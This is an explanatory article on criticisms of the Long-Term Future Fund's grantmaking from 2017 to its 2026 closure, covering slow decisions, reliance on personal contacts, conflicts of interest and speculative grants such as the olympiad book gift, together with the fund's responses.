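# Criticisms of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking and the fund's responses

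## What the fund is and how it decides on grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations to make grants to people and organisations trying to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence. It was part of EA Funds, an organisation that runs several such funds for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. From 2017 until it closed in August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of around $42,000 each. It specialised in small, early and speculative work, such as a year of one researcher's time or the first months of a new project. For most of those years, donors, applicants and some former managers criticised the fund for favouring people its managers knew, backing individuals with few achievements,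 deciding slowly and telling rejected applicants little.

The LTFF's first money came from individuals. In early 2017, 403 donors gave to EA Funds, which recorded $118,342 for the LTFF, along with recurring donations of $8,151 a month. Larger donors followed, including Open Philanthropy, a much bigger funder of the same field that also employed some of the people who chose the LTFF's grants.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018), or CEA, the charity that built EA Funds, gave two reasons for small donors to let a fund choose for them. People often set up a monthly donation and then rarely review it, and a few people with expertise could do the research once so that every donor did not have to repeat it. When EA Funds made the case again in 2026, for the LTFF's successor, it put more weight on access to giving opportunities. It argued that a person giving alone mostly hears about organisations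 with publicity staff and established networks, which tend to need more money least, and must also check and pay each grantee themselves. Both accounts make an exception for well-connected donors, who may know of a promising project before any fund does. CEA at first expected the managed funds to improve the average donation significantly, but by 2018 it was less sure.

A donor who delegates in this way relies on other people's judgement and has little to assess it by except how they make decisions and what they publish. The LTFF drew criticism for both within eighteen months.

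### One manager, and the complaints of 2018

When EA Funds opened to the public in February 2017, the LTFF had a single manager, Nick Beckstead. He was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and also ran a second fund for building the effective altruism community. The idea was that he could use donors' money for grants he came across and wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy, which would take him little extra time. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own spending in the area grew so quickly.

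By July 2018 the fund's website showed one grant, of about $14,000, and more than $1 million had yet to be granted. In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, Gaensbauer (2018) compared this with two sister funds, whose managers had paid out $1.5 million and $750,000 that spring. CEA staff had promised updates that did not appear. Donors read on the fund's web page that its manager, Beckstead, had a record of backing newer organisations, but he wrote in an April 2018 update that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects and expected to support organisations he already knew.

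Beckstead's reason was that he didn't have time to vet projects. He worried less about wasting money than about doing harm, since a badly chosen project might represent important ideas poorly, or might fail but linger and keep a better one from replacing it. He pointed small applicants to EA Grants, another CEA programme, which was closed to applications when Gaensbauer checked. Gaensbauer asked donors to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until CEA published a plan or added managers.

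Gaensbauer feared that most of the money would sit for almost two years, but Beckstead had committed in April to spending everything by 1 July, and in his reply to Gaensbauer on 23 July he wrote that he had recently recommended grants that would use up the balance. The complaint about secrecy looks stronger in hindsight. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Beckstead had raised the idea of stepping down when he drafted the April update, and the search for successors began in late May. Donors did not know this, and even in July Beckstead described a manager with more time only as a possibility under consideration. Given this timing, the complaint probably did not cause the change of management, though it may have hurried the announcement.

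CEA regretted not communicating more openly. It began showing each fund's balance on the website, after finding that some earlier balances included donations that never arrived, apparently because people had been testing the donation form. It also planned to replace the single manager with a committee that would make grants about twice a year or more, partly because it worried about drawing every manager from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw as chair, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer.

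The fund's grantmaking changed when the committee replaced Beckstead. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an outside review, found that Beckstead's two rounds went mostly to established organisations and came with uninformative write-ups. The committee made more grants, explained them at greater length and funded more speculative projects.

### The April 2019 round

Habryka described the committee's procedure in comments on its April 2019 grant announcement, posted on the movement's online forum (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Applications had been open for about a month when the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. This brought the available money to about $1.2 million, more than all the fund's previous grants combined, and the committee reopened applications for another two weeks. It received nearly 100 applications.

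The managers put the applications in a spreadsheet, with a column for each of the five members and the two advisers. Everyone read the applications mostly independently and scored each from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The committee then met by video to discuss every application that at least one person thought was a good idea. Between meetings, members called references, interviewed some applicants and debated their disagreements in pairs, such as whether a whole line of research could work or how far the fund should support individuals. Scores changed considerably as a result. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

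Habryka gave several reasons why applications failed. Some plans had risks that the applicant had not thought through, some had very ambitious aims but few resources, some he could not understand, and some had only a weak connection to effective altruism. Other plans seemed good, but he had no time to find out whether the applicant could carry them out, which favoured people the managers had already dealt with.

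The fund also excluded requests below its $10,000 minimum. Habryka defended the minimum with a rough estimate that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 in staff time and other risks. Commenters disputed both the estimate and the conclusion he drew from it. One argued that a $5,000 grant could easily do $50,000 worth of good, so a $2,000 cost was a reason to weigh small requests more carefully rather than refuse them; a fixed minimum also gave applicants an incentive to ask for more than they needed. This objection seems right, although the estimate left out the managers' own reading time. Including that time would raise the sensible minimum somewhat, but it is hard to see how it would justify $10,000.

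Some members were unhappy with the scoring for a different reason. Habryka thought it encouraged too much consensus, so that many of the top-scoring applications were ones everybody considered vaguely good and nobody was necessarily excited about. Adding up scores could favor such applications. Suppose all seven voters give one application a +1, for a total of 7. A second application gets +5 from one member who knows the subject well, +1 from another and zero from the rest, for a total of 6. The first ranks higher, which may well be the wrong order for a fund that expects a few large successes to make up for many failures.

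In the second half of the month-long review, the committee tried another method. Each member proposed how to spend two shares of the total budget, one of 15% and one of 45%. Members had mostly free choice over the grants in their 15% share, unless a colleague vetoed them. The committee then added up the proposals from the 45% shares until the money ran out. With five members, the discretionary shares could in principle cover three quarters of the budget. This shifted substantial power from the group to individual members, with the veto as the main check.

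In practice, the two methods gave roughly the same list. The second added one grant and dropped another, and the committee went with the second. This is only weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because the same people were dividing the money after weeks of discussion had already brought their scores closer together. If they had started with new applications, individual discretion might have produced a rather different list.

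The fund then recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Of this, $250,000 was for three established organisations: $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and $50,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ought, which both work on making AI safe. The other 20 grants averaged about $34,000. CEA still had to check that each grant was legal, practicable and within its charitable purposes before it could go ahead. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund ultimately made 21 grants worth $875,150. Private donors paid for the other two.

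### What other funders would have missed

One commenter under the announcement tried to quantify what donors had gained by delegating. The commenter counted a recommendation as unique to the fund if neither individual donors nor a large funder such as Open Philanthropy would otherwise have found or paid for it. By this measure, 20 of the 23 recommendations were unique, all except those to the three established organisations. The 20 were worth $673,150, or about 73% of the money.

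The commenter reached this figure by sorting grantees by type, assuming that individuals and new projects would have gone unnoticed, and did not ask any of the 20 where else they had applied. The assumption is doubtful for three of them. A sister fund, the EA Meta Fund, was already splitting the cost of one, a postdoctoral position at Harvard. The other two were recommendations that private donors ended up funding. At least one of those donors knew of the application to the LTFF, so the fund may have helped to find a project that turned out not to need its money. Removing all three still leaves 17 of 23, and it is probably still true that the committee was reaching people whom Beckstead said he had no time to consider.

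A larger assumption is that the unique grants were good ones. The commenter acknowledged this and offered a more cautious count, which excluded four grants worth $138,000 that several people had raised doubts about. That left 16 grants worth $535,150, or 58% of the money. But the absence of complaints in a forum thread is weak evidence that a grant was good. Other funders may overlook a project because it is small and obscure, or they may see it and decline for good reason, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

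### From committee to closure

The committee's membership changed, but its members still worked part-time. Wage became chair in 2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), and Vollmer and Sam Deere named Asya Bergal as the next chair in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). In the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session in December 2020 (2020), Habryka compared the fund's role to venture funding, in which others take over once a project has established itself. He thought the light procedure suited small projects but could not hold a large organisation to account. Money was also a limit, since three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used almost the whole budget.

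That budget soon grew. In 2022 the fund made about 250 grants worth about $10 million, according to Zhang (2023), one of its managers. That is more than a quarter of all the money it ever gave. Habryka estimated that the fund handled this volume with the equivalent of around one and a half full-time staff. Bergal was then both chair of the LTFF and an employee of Open Philanthropy, and the fund was looking for a successor. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, had announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that Open Philanthropy would match donations while the two organisations became more independent of each other.

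The fund's relationship with CEA changed twice. EA Funds began operating independently of CEA in December 2020, as Max Dalton and Vollmer explained in *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (2020), although both remained projects of a parent charity, Effective Ventures. When Effective Ventures wound down, the two left it as a single organisation under CEA's name. Parikh, Zachary Robinson and Oscar Howie set out this plan in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025). The move halted processing of new grant recommendations for two months in the summer of 2025.

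On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced that the LTFF was closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives reasons that have little to do with the criticisms of previous years. Parikh and the other managers had found work they considered more valuable, and many other funders of AI safety now existed. There was also friction with CEA. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, were legally awkward for a charity or risky for its reputation, and Parikh had begun to avoid them. Parikh decided against giving the LTFF name to a new team, reasoning that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

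About $3.7 million remained. Roughly $0.9 million goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF's managers direct the other $2.8 million or so to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka recently started. There, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

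The LTFF no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Its managers said they would still answer everyone with a pending application, and they passed most of these applications on to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' consent. New applicants can apply at any time to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which is part of CEA and has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, with Parikh as an adviser. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000.

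## Reliance on personal contacts and conflicts of interest

Critics of the LTFF objected that applicants whom the managers knew, or knew of through a friend, had an easier path to a grant than strangers did. They also objected to conflicts of interest, since managers sometimes judged applications from their own friends, colleagues or employers. A fund could solve either problem without solving the other. For instance, if it stopped managers from voting on their friends' applications, it might still turn away strangers because nobody had time to vet them.

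### The cost of checking a stranger

The shortage of vetting time favoured familiar applicants in April 2019, but Habryka didn't think applicants needed to know a fund manager personally. In the comments on the fund's announcement, he wrote that he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees whose grants he wrote up. He thought it mattered more whether someone he trusted could vouch for them, or whether they had shown good judgement in public, for example on the movement's forum. One applicant was referred by the economist Tyler Cowen. Habryka had been in only one email exchange with Cowen, but he counted the referral in the applicant's favour because he thought well of Cowen's writing and grantmaking.

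Six of the 14 grantees had never met Habryka, so strangers could succeed, but how much harder it was for them depends on how many of the roughly 75 unsuccessful applicants he knew, which can't be worked out from that figure. If he knew about half of them, the 8 grantees he had dealt with are close to what chance would produce, but if he knew a tenth, knowing him was a very large advantage.

Habryka estimated that a manager who had only a written application would need at least 5 more hours, and often 10, to contact the applicant, hold interviews, collect references and think the case through. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He put the extra work for 100 applications at 250 to 500 hours, enough to occupy two or three of the five managers full-time for the month. But at 5 to 10 hours each, 100 applications would take 500 to 1,000 hours. His total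 fits the roughly 50 applications he expected to remain after an early screening. He then adjusted for the screening again, which reduced his estimate to about two full-time people. The work remaining after screening would actually take 250 to 500 hours, or one and a half to three full-time people, so his final estimate was about right.

One commenter replied that two people working for a month did not seem excessive when the fund was giving away nearly $1 million. Another commenter had worked out that Habryka's figures implied a value of about $85 an hour for CEA staff time. At that rate, the extra vetting would have cost between $21,000 and $43,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the money recommended. Someone else proposed spending about 5% of the fund on staff, including a permanent secretariat to answer questions, gather missing information from applicants and perhaps remove unsuitable applications.

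Habryka's main objection was that spending money would not help find the right people, because few people had a record of good judgement in this field and nearly all of them already had full-time jobs. He was more open to hiring someone part-time for interviews and background research, though he wasn't sure who would manage that person. This was probably the most practical suggestion, since much of the 5 to 10 hours is spent on calls and reference checks that a capable assistant could do.

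Commenters also suggested that managers judge proposals without seeing who wrote them, or score applicants' past achievements in a more structured way. Blind review would remove favouritism, but it fits poorly with a fund that mostly backed individuals. When somebody asks for a year's salary to do independent research, the person may matter more than the proposal. Structured scoring of past work avoids this problem. Habryka's reply dealt with the hours that anonymous review would take and largely didn't address structured scoring.

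Habryka published his doubts about the policy work of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group that had applied to the fund, while admitting that policy was not his field. The institute's representative suggested that outside specialists review such applications, and offered to be one of them. Habryka answered that his opinion was only one of five and that other managers knew more about policy. Peer review would have brought in more expertise, but it might not have made the fund less insular, because reviewers in such a small field would often know the applicants too. The same representative also cited research suggesting that scientific reviewers favour work from their own discipline.

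Another commenter blamed geography, believing that most managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and shared a social circle. Habryka said that he was the only manager who lived there, and that CEA had chosen the committee so that its members' networks would not overlap. He also disputed that managers picked people they had met at parties, saying he knew most of his contacts from working with them. He thought a few hours of joint work revealed more than an interview in which the applicant was trying to impress him. That is likely true, but people outside the network had fewer chances to work with a manager.

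The complaint continued after the 2019 committee's tenure. A later commenter with experience in airborne disease transmission was surprised by how little outside expertise the movement used on pandemics, and thought that funders' preference for people who shared their values could lead them to fund friends and friends of friends. A fund manager asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected ones, but the commenter preferred to discuss them in private. By contrast, Parikh described the LTFF in EA Funds' closing announcement as a place where people with promising early projects could apply without an introduction. Anyone could apply, but the dispute was about how the fund assessed applications.

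### Policy projects and private references

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) argued that the fund invited policy applications but almost never paid for new policy projects. The author, who had received one of the fund's few policy grants in 2019, knew of five other applicants who seemed competent but were rejected, including three groups hoping to start something like a think tank. Some applicants had heard that an anonymous person had vetoed their project, and that the fund could not say who or why. The author suspected that funders felt safe only with very senior people they already knew well.

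Bergal, then the fund's chair, confirmed much of this. The fund regularly paid for policy research, but Bergal set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers, because a clumsy project might promote a harmful policy, make an issue partisan or give officials a poor impression of everyone who worked on it. Bergal could recall only about three such grants in the previous year, two of them to new projects. Habryka added that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, so the public record understated the number of policy grants. Even so, three is very few for a fund that made about 250 grants in 2022.

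Bergal relied heavily on advisers in the field to judge borderline policy projects, and gave more weight to those whose judgement Bergal trusted. Bergal found that these advisers disagreed a surprising amount, so the choice of adviser made a big difference. Personal trust therefore affected decisions even about applicants whom no manager had met.

weeatquince worried about what happens when several advisers with different views can each block a project. If each of them independently objects to 40% of projects, a project that needs the approval of two has a 36% chance, and one that needs three has a 22% chance. Habryka replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts. But he accepted that a negative opinion usually ended a policy application, and that the fund might be consulting more people about policy than about other subjects.

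There is still a good argument for private references. Other funders have already turned down some of the people who apply to a small fund, and may have had good reasons that they didn't share. A fund that looks only at written proposals will tend to fund these projects, a problem known as adverse selection. Bergal said the fund had declined projects, in policy and other areas, after someone privately shared worrying information, and had not told the applicants what the information was or who gave it. In an appeal for donations, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, EA Funds listed helping to identify harmful projects as one of its uses. The appeal also mentioned the danger of information cascades, in which people copy one another's judgements until one early opinion looks like a consensus.

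Applicants can correct a bad impression when they hear about it, as the EA Hotel did in 2019. Habryka had reservations about the hotel, a guesthouse in Blackpool that gave free lodging to people working on effective altruism projects, partly because he thought its founders had been too eager for press coverage. He told the owner, who said that journalists had turned up uninvited and that the hotel had since refused around 20 media requests. Habryka then wrote that his criticism was mostly false. If he had kept it private, it would probably have counted against the hotel in later rounds as well.

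FJehn (2025) made a similar complaint about policy in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, posted that August. FJehn could find no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity, although the author and several acquaintances had applied. This may reflect the managers' priorities more than their social circle, but applicants would have saved time if the fund had stated those priorities more clearly.

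### Two grants with disclosed conflicts

The April 2019 announcement disclosed two ties between a manager and a grant that manager recommended. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan to develop ways of proving what particular AI systems can and cannot represent internally. Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a software company the two had founded. Zhu mentioned this as part of Srinivasan's work history and did not discuss it as a possible source of bias. Zhu justified the grant by saying that the research directions were promising and that every conversation with Srinivasan taught Zhu a lot about AI safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the work later.

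Zhu gave almost the same reasons for two other grants, so there is no sign of special treatment for a former business partner. But such reasons are very hard for a donor to check. For one of those grants, Zhu also cited a recommendation from a researcher at the institute, whereas the write-up for Srinivasan named no outside reference.

The other case was Habryka's recommendation of $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the largest grant of the round. Habryka ran LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, and was technically a CFAR employee because of how CFAR provided the site with operational support. He disclosed this in an edit to the announcement. He said that LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring, and that he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR as an organisation, although working one floor away made him slightly more reluctant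 to speak harshly of individuals there.

The write-up partly supports him. Habryka complained that all of CFAR's founding staff had left, that it was struggling to attract talented people and that its staff seemed unexcited by the introductory workshops he valued most. He recommended the grant anyway, because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute and might otherwise have had to lay off staff. He also admitted that he had not had time to work out what its future looked like. It is hard to know whether a manager with no connection to CFAR would have given it the same benefit of the doubt.

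At the time the fund had only an informal procedure for conflicts of interest. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, described it in a comment beside the application in the shared spreadsheet. The other managers then decided whether that person should withdraw from voting. Later in 2019 Habryka said that the committee had so far always agreed with the conflicted manager's own view. If a conflicted vote had affected the result, the fund described the conflict in its write-up and sometimes added a second opinion. In the August 2019 round, for example, Habryka wrote his own assessment of a grantee with whom Zhu had some connection.

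### The 2020 draft policy

*Request for Feedback* (Habryka 2020), posted that February, proposed a much more detailed set of rules. Managers would have to disclose some conflicts to colleagues, and the fund would have to make some public if it recommended the grant. Other conflicts would require the manager to withdraw from the vote or would prevent the grant altogether.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
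|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
| Close family relationship | Recusal |
| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago (as a guideline, more than three dates or two weeks) | Public disclosure if the manager voted and the fund made the grant |
| The applicant and the manager share a romantic partner | Same |
| Shared home | Same |
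| The manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on the applicant for money | Same |
| Close friendship (around four hours a month together over the past year) | Disclosure, no recusal |
| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure, no recusal |
| The manager is considering the applicant for another job or grant | Disclosure, no recusal |
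| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

The manager had more discretion over other factors: past quarrels, membership of a rival group, competing projects, favours owed, large differences in power, and intense shared experiences such as retreats or drug use.

These rules supplemented CEA's draft policy for all its funds, which dealt with managers' own organisations. Under CEA's draft, managers could not propose a grant to their employer, vote for one or argue for one that a colleague had proposed. They could only present relevant facts neutrally. If these rules had applied in April 2019, Habryka could not have recommended the CFAR grant, assuming his technical employment counted. Zhu could still have recommended Srinivasan, because a past business partnership required only disclosure.

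Several commenters objected to publishing managers' past relationships, since this might embarrass applicants or deter them from applying. Others thought the references to sex and drugs would put off cautious donors. Habryka defended the detail, saying that more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, which vaguer policies had failed to address. To protect applicants' privacy, he suggested letting them read the write-up before publication and ask for a new vote without the conflicted manager, which would make the disclosure unnecessary.

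Because the fund did not publish rejections, it would not publish the conflicts of interest behind them either. Donors might learn that a manager had voted to fund a friend, but not that one had voted against a rival. Habryka acknowledged that this left many decisions without accountability and said he didn't know what else to do.

### Whether friends should step aside

The sharpest disagreement was over close friendships. The commenter willbradshaw thought that managers obviously should not vote on grants to close friends or active collaborators, and that they should disclose even ordinary friendships. Larks, who wrote an annual review of AI safety charities, added that recused managers should leave the decision entirely and let other managers do the research.

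Habryka objected because usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to have ties to the people involved. The committee as a whole could not spend more than about an hour on each grant, so if the best-informed manager withdrew, the others would have to take that person's word or pass up some of the most valuable grants. He preferred to keep the conflicted manager's vote and put more effort into outside references.

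He and another commenter also pointed to Open Philanthropy, which accepts that its staff will often be friends with people in the fields they fund. Larks thought the comparison failed because Open Philanthropy mostly advised a few wealthy individuals who could ask for private details, whereas the LTFF's donors had only what the fund published.

In May 2020 Vollmer asked why recusal was such a problem, since a recused manager could still tell the others everything they needed to know. Habryka answered that in practice recused managers stop arguing for the grant, and that a loosely connected committee wouldn't manage to get the information from them. Vollmer's position seems stronger. Once colleagues have heard what a conflicted manager knows, that manager's vote adds weight to one side but no information. The committee could also have prevented the silence by asking for a written case. The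 shortage of time is harder to overcome. But if only one manager understood a project, the others were also unlikely to raise an informed objection to a biased recommendation, which makes a friend's vote more worrying.

In December 2020, Vollmer, by then running EA Funds, answered a question about the LTFF's biggest mistakes in the fund's public question session. He thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good and some of the community's criticisms were correct, but he would not name the grants for fear of harming the recipients. He also said the fund should have communicated better about conflicts of interest, because donors had suspected conflicts in some 2019 grants where none existed or where the fund had handled them properly. He could recall one case that the fund may not have handled well, and he believed its improved policies would prevent a repeat. He still hoped to publish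 an updated policy.

Vollmer's concession was limited because he did not identify the case. Readers cannot tell from his answer whether he meant Srinivasan, CFAR or something donors never heard about.

### Open Philanthropy and the final grants

Bergal chaired the LTFF while working for Open Philanthropy, the most obvious alternative funder for many of the LTFF's applicants. This created an institutional conflict of interest. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had rejected might reasonably wonder how independent a second opinion from the LTFF would be.

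Parikh's 2023 update set out a plan to separate EA Funds from Open Philanthropy. The chairs of the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund would step down, and EA Funds was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund again. Parikh hoped this would make projects less dependent on a single funder and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. A commenter noted that Open Philanthropy staff could still serve as ordinary fund managers under the plan.

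Bergal then stepped down as chair, as described in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, and Parikh later led the fund. Financial independence from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was harder to achieve. The LTFF sought about $2.7 million from the public over six months but expected to receive only $720,000.

The LTFF's closure created another conflict, because most of the remaining money goes through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, and both he and Parikh are taking part in its first funding round. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee, worth up to $140,000 on $2.8 million. A commenter under EA Funds' announcement welcomed this but saw a more serious conflict in who receives the grants, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter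 considered this inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as the managers acknowledged it.

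## Grants to people with little track record

The LTFF often, and deliberately, funded people who had done little that a donor could look up and judge. In the fund's December 2020 question session, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, said it practised "hits-based giving". It would back projects that would probably fail, because it expected a few large successes to make up for them. Critics doubted that the successes were coming, and donors had very little public evidence either way.

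### The case for early grants

Gleave argued that employers sensibly avoid applicants who might turn out to be either excellent or poor, because firing people damages morale and supervising interns takes a lot of time. A grant for a period of independent work lets such a person build a portfolio, which makes hiring them less risky. Many of the fund's grants to individuals paid for career changes or one-off projects. The fund set a higher bar for renewals, since by then it could see how the work was going.

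A commenter added that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so scarce that a rejection was weak evidence against an applicant. Bergal agreed, and Gleave largely did too. The managers disagreed about how long people should stay independent. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone and preferred grantees to join organisations that could offer structure and mentoring, while some colleagues worried more about bad incentives in academia. The commenter replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had worked without mentors in the field. That is true of the founders who succeeded, but it leaves out anyone who tried the same thing and failed.

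The fund also relied on others to take over supporting its grantees. Habryka was trying to get better at predicting which projects could later win long-term support elsewhere. The managers sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but they had no systematic way of helping grantees find further funding. One questioner worried that a grant would not be enough to sustain independent work, and that people would return to safer jobs in academia or at established organisations.

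Grants to individuals and new projects averaged roughly $34,000 in April 2019. If one in ten grants of that size succeeds, each success must be worth at least $340,000 for the fund to break even, and more if some of the failures do harm. The managers must also be better than chance at picking promising people.

Some of these premises are easy to test, since anyone can look up where former grantees work now and who pays them. The fund could have tested its managers' judgement by comparing their original scores with later results, or by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected. Valuing a success is much harder, because the aim is to lower the probability of a catastrophe that might not have happened anyway.

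### Books for olympiad medallists

The best-known dispute about a speculative grant concerned $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin, which Habryka recommended in April 2019. The money was for giving printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 medallists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The book is a fan fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, free to read online, whose characters investigate their world by forming and testing hypotheses.

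In the fund's announcement, Habryka considered how the book affects its readers, whether medallists were the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the project. He thought the book taught scientific reasoning unusually well, and that medallists were very able and young enough not to have made their main career decisions. He was least sure of the team, since he didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin was coordinating with two groups that had run similar projects, and Habryka saw little downside.

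A commenter called Morgan objected that effective altruism requires evidence and careful analysis, and that even a risky grant needs strong reasoning where evidence is missing. Morgan argued that if the aim was to interest medallists in effective altruism, introductory books such as *Doing Good Better* were more relevant and much cheaper than $43 a set, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, Morgan argued, medallists hardly needed it. Morgan also thought that Yagudin's group had promised the books before it had the money, and that a newcomer who read about the grant would lose faith in the movement.

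On the point about promises, Yagudin said his group had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if a sponsor came forward. He and Habryka also had a good answer on the cheaper books: the organisers had read the novel, were glad to give it as a prize, and would probably not have accepted the alternatives. Habryka added that he didn't want to recruit teenagers into a movement at all, and that helping them think well about the long-term future mattered more than whether they joined.

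It was less clear whether medallists needed help with reasoning. Ben Pace, another commenter, distinguished skill at competition problems from thinking clearly about important questions. He had known students at Oxford who could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. Someone else cited Agarwal and Gaule's finding that gold medallists at the international olympiad are 50 times as likely as doctoral graduates of the ten leading American programmes to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. This finding supports the choice of audience, but it is not evidence about whether a novel would change what medallists did.

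Habryka replied to the criticism about evidence that his write-up was among the longest of the round. He thought grantmakers should fund whatever they believed most effective, even when their reasons were hard to convey, and then explain as much as they could. His main evidence was that a substantial number of leading people in the community had joined because of the book, including some of the round's grantees and managers. This shows that the book can change a career, but not how often it does so among the hundreds of thousands of people who, by his account, had read it. In answer to a different objection, he said the book was already fairly well known among olympiad participants. If so, many of the medallists most likely to enjoy it had probably read it already, and the gift would achieve less.

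Still, the grant cost slightly less than the $30,000 that the fund recommended for each of several independent researchers in the same round. One additional good researcher among the 650 medallists, or about 0.15%, might have justified it. Nobody in the discussion could show whether the true success rate was higher or lower. The two competitions took place in different years, so the fund could have paid for the first, surveyed the recipients and then decided about the second. Habryka did want to see how the project went before paying for books at other competitions.

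Yagudin explained that $43 a set was an upper limit, and that he expected to pay $34 to $40 for the girls' olympiad and less for the larger order. Commenters also questioned the format. Each set was four hardbacks, about 2,000 pages in all, and several people thought this would intimidate readers and suggested printing only the opening chapters. Habryka thought a full set made a more impressive prize and was easier to lend. He had lent his own to at least five people, and perhaps one of them would have read the book if he had given them only a link or the first few chapters.

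The risk to the movement's reputation was harder to settle. One commenter pointed out that some recipients might think the book badly written or dislike fan fiction, and hold this against the people who gave it to them. Habryka answered that the books would carry no mention of effective altruism, only a pamphlet for two summer programmes. Another commenter thought the danger came from the public announcement, and that the fund should have made the grant privately or not at all. A private grant would have avoided the embarrassment, but it would also have hidden from donors the kind of decision they might want to know about.

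### Open-ended grants

Several other recommendations, including $20,000 for independent research in collaboration with John Salvatier, left the recipient largely free to decide what to do. When a commenter asked what the research would be, Habryka said he mainly expected work on how experts in different fields can pass on their skills, but wanted the grantee to feel free to try something else if that went badly. A critic thought the fund should have defined the grant much more concretely before paying.

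Another $20,000 was for work on preventing burnout and raising productivity in the community. One commenter was happy to back promising newcomers but thought the fund should expect much more concrete evidence from anyone who had already worked in the field for two years. The commenter also did not think the fund should support the planned activities. Another commenter liked the idea of paying people's living costs between projects but suggested that the EA Hotel could do it more cheaply. By one figure in the thread, the hotel cost about $7,500 per person per year.

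Habryka acknowledged how much he relied on his assessment of the applicants. He was least confident about a $10,000 grant for someone to study machine learning independently before a doctorate. He had not had time to talk to the applicant properly, but he recommended the grant because the sum was small, serious harm was unlikely, and the applicant had used an earlier grant to run a well-received event. He also recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings, although he doubted that this line of research would solve the main problems. He admired Turner for tackling hard questions early and asking for criticism in public, and he relied on the views of other researchers who thought more highly of the research.

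Grants that back a person and not a project are difficult to assess afterwards because it is unclear what would count as failure. One commenter asked what success would look like for each grant and whether the fund planned to check. Habryka said the managers did not have time for proper follow-up, but that he would look closely at past results when grantees applied again. That would cover many grantees, but those whose projects came to nothing are probably the least likely to reapply.

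### The two grants that the fund did not pay

In April 2019, the fund's managers recommended $923,150 in grants, but the fund paid out $48,000 less. The difference equals the grant for the olympiad books plus the $20,000 grant for work on burnout. EA Funds listed both as recommendations that CEA had not approved, but CEA rejected only one of them.

CEA turned down the $20,000 grant because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA declined that too, saying it fell outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew about the application then funded it. A private donor also funded the book grant, but before CEA had reached a decision, so neither critics nor Habryka's supporters can cite CEA's judgement on it.

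The LTFF's donors therefore paid for only two of the four disputed grants left out of the cautious count of the fund's unique grants: $20,000 for research with Salvatier and $70,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus. Some commenters thought Metaculus should have raised money from investors.

### How the early grants turned out

Nuño Sempere's 2021 review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, was the first public attempt to find out what the grants had achieved. It covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged whether the project had done what the fund hoped or something similarly valuable.

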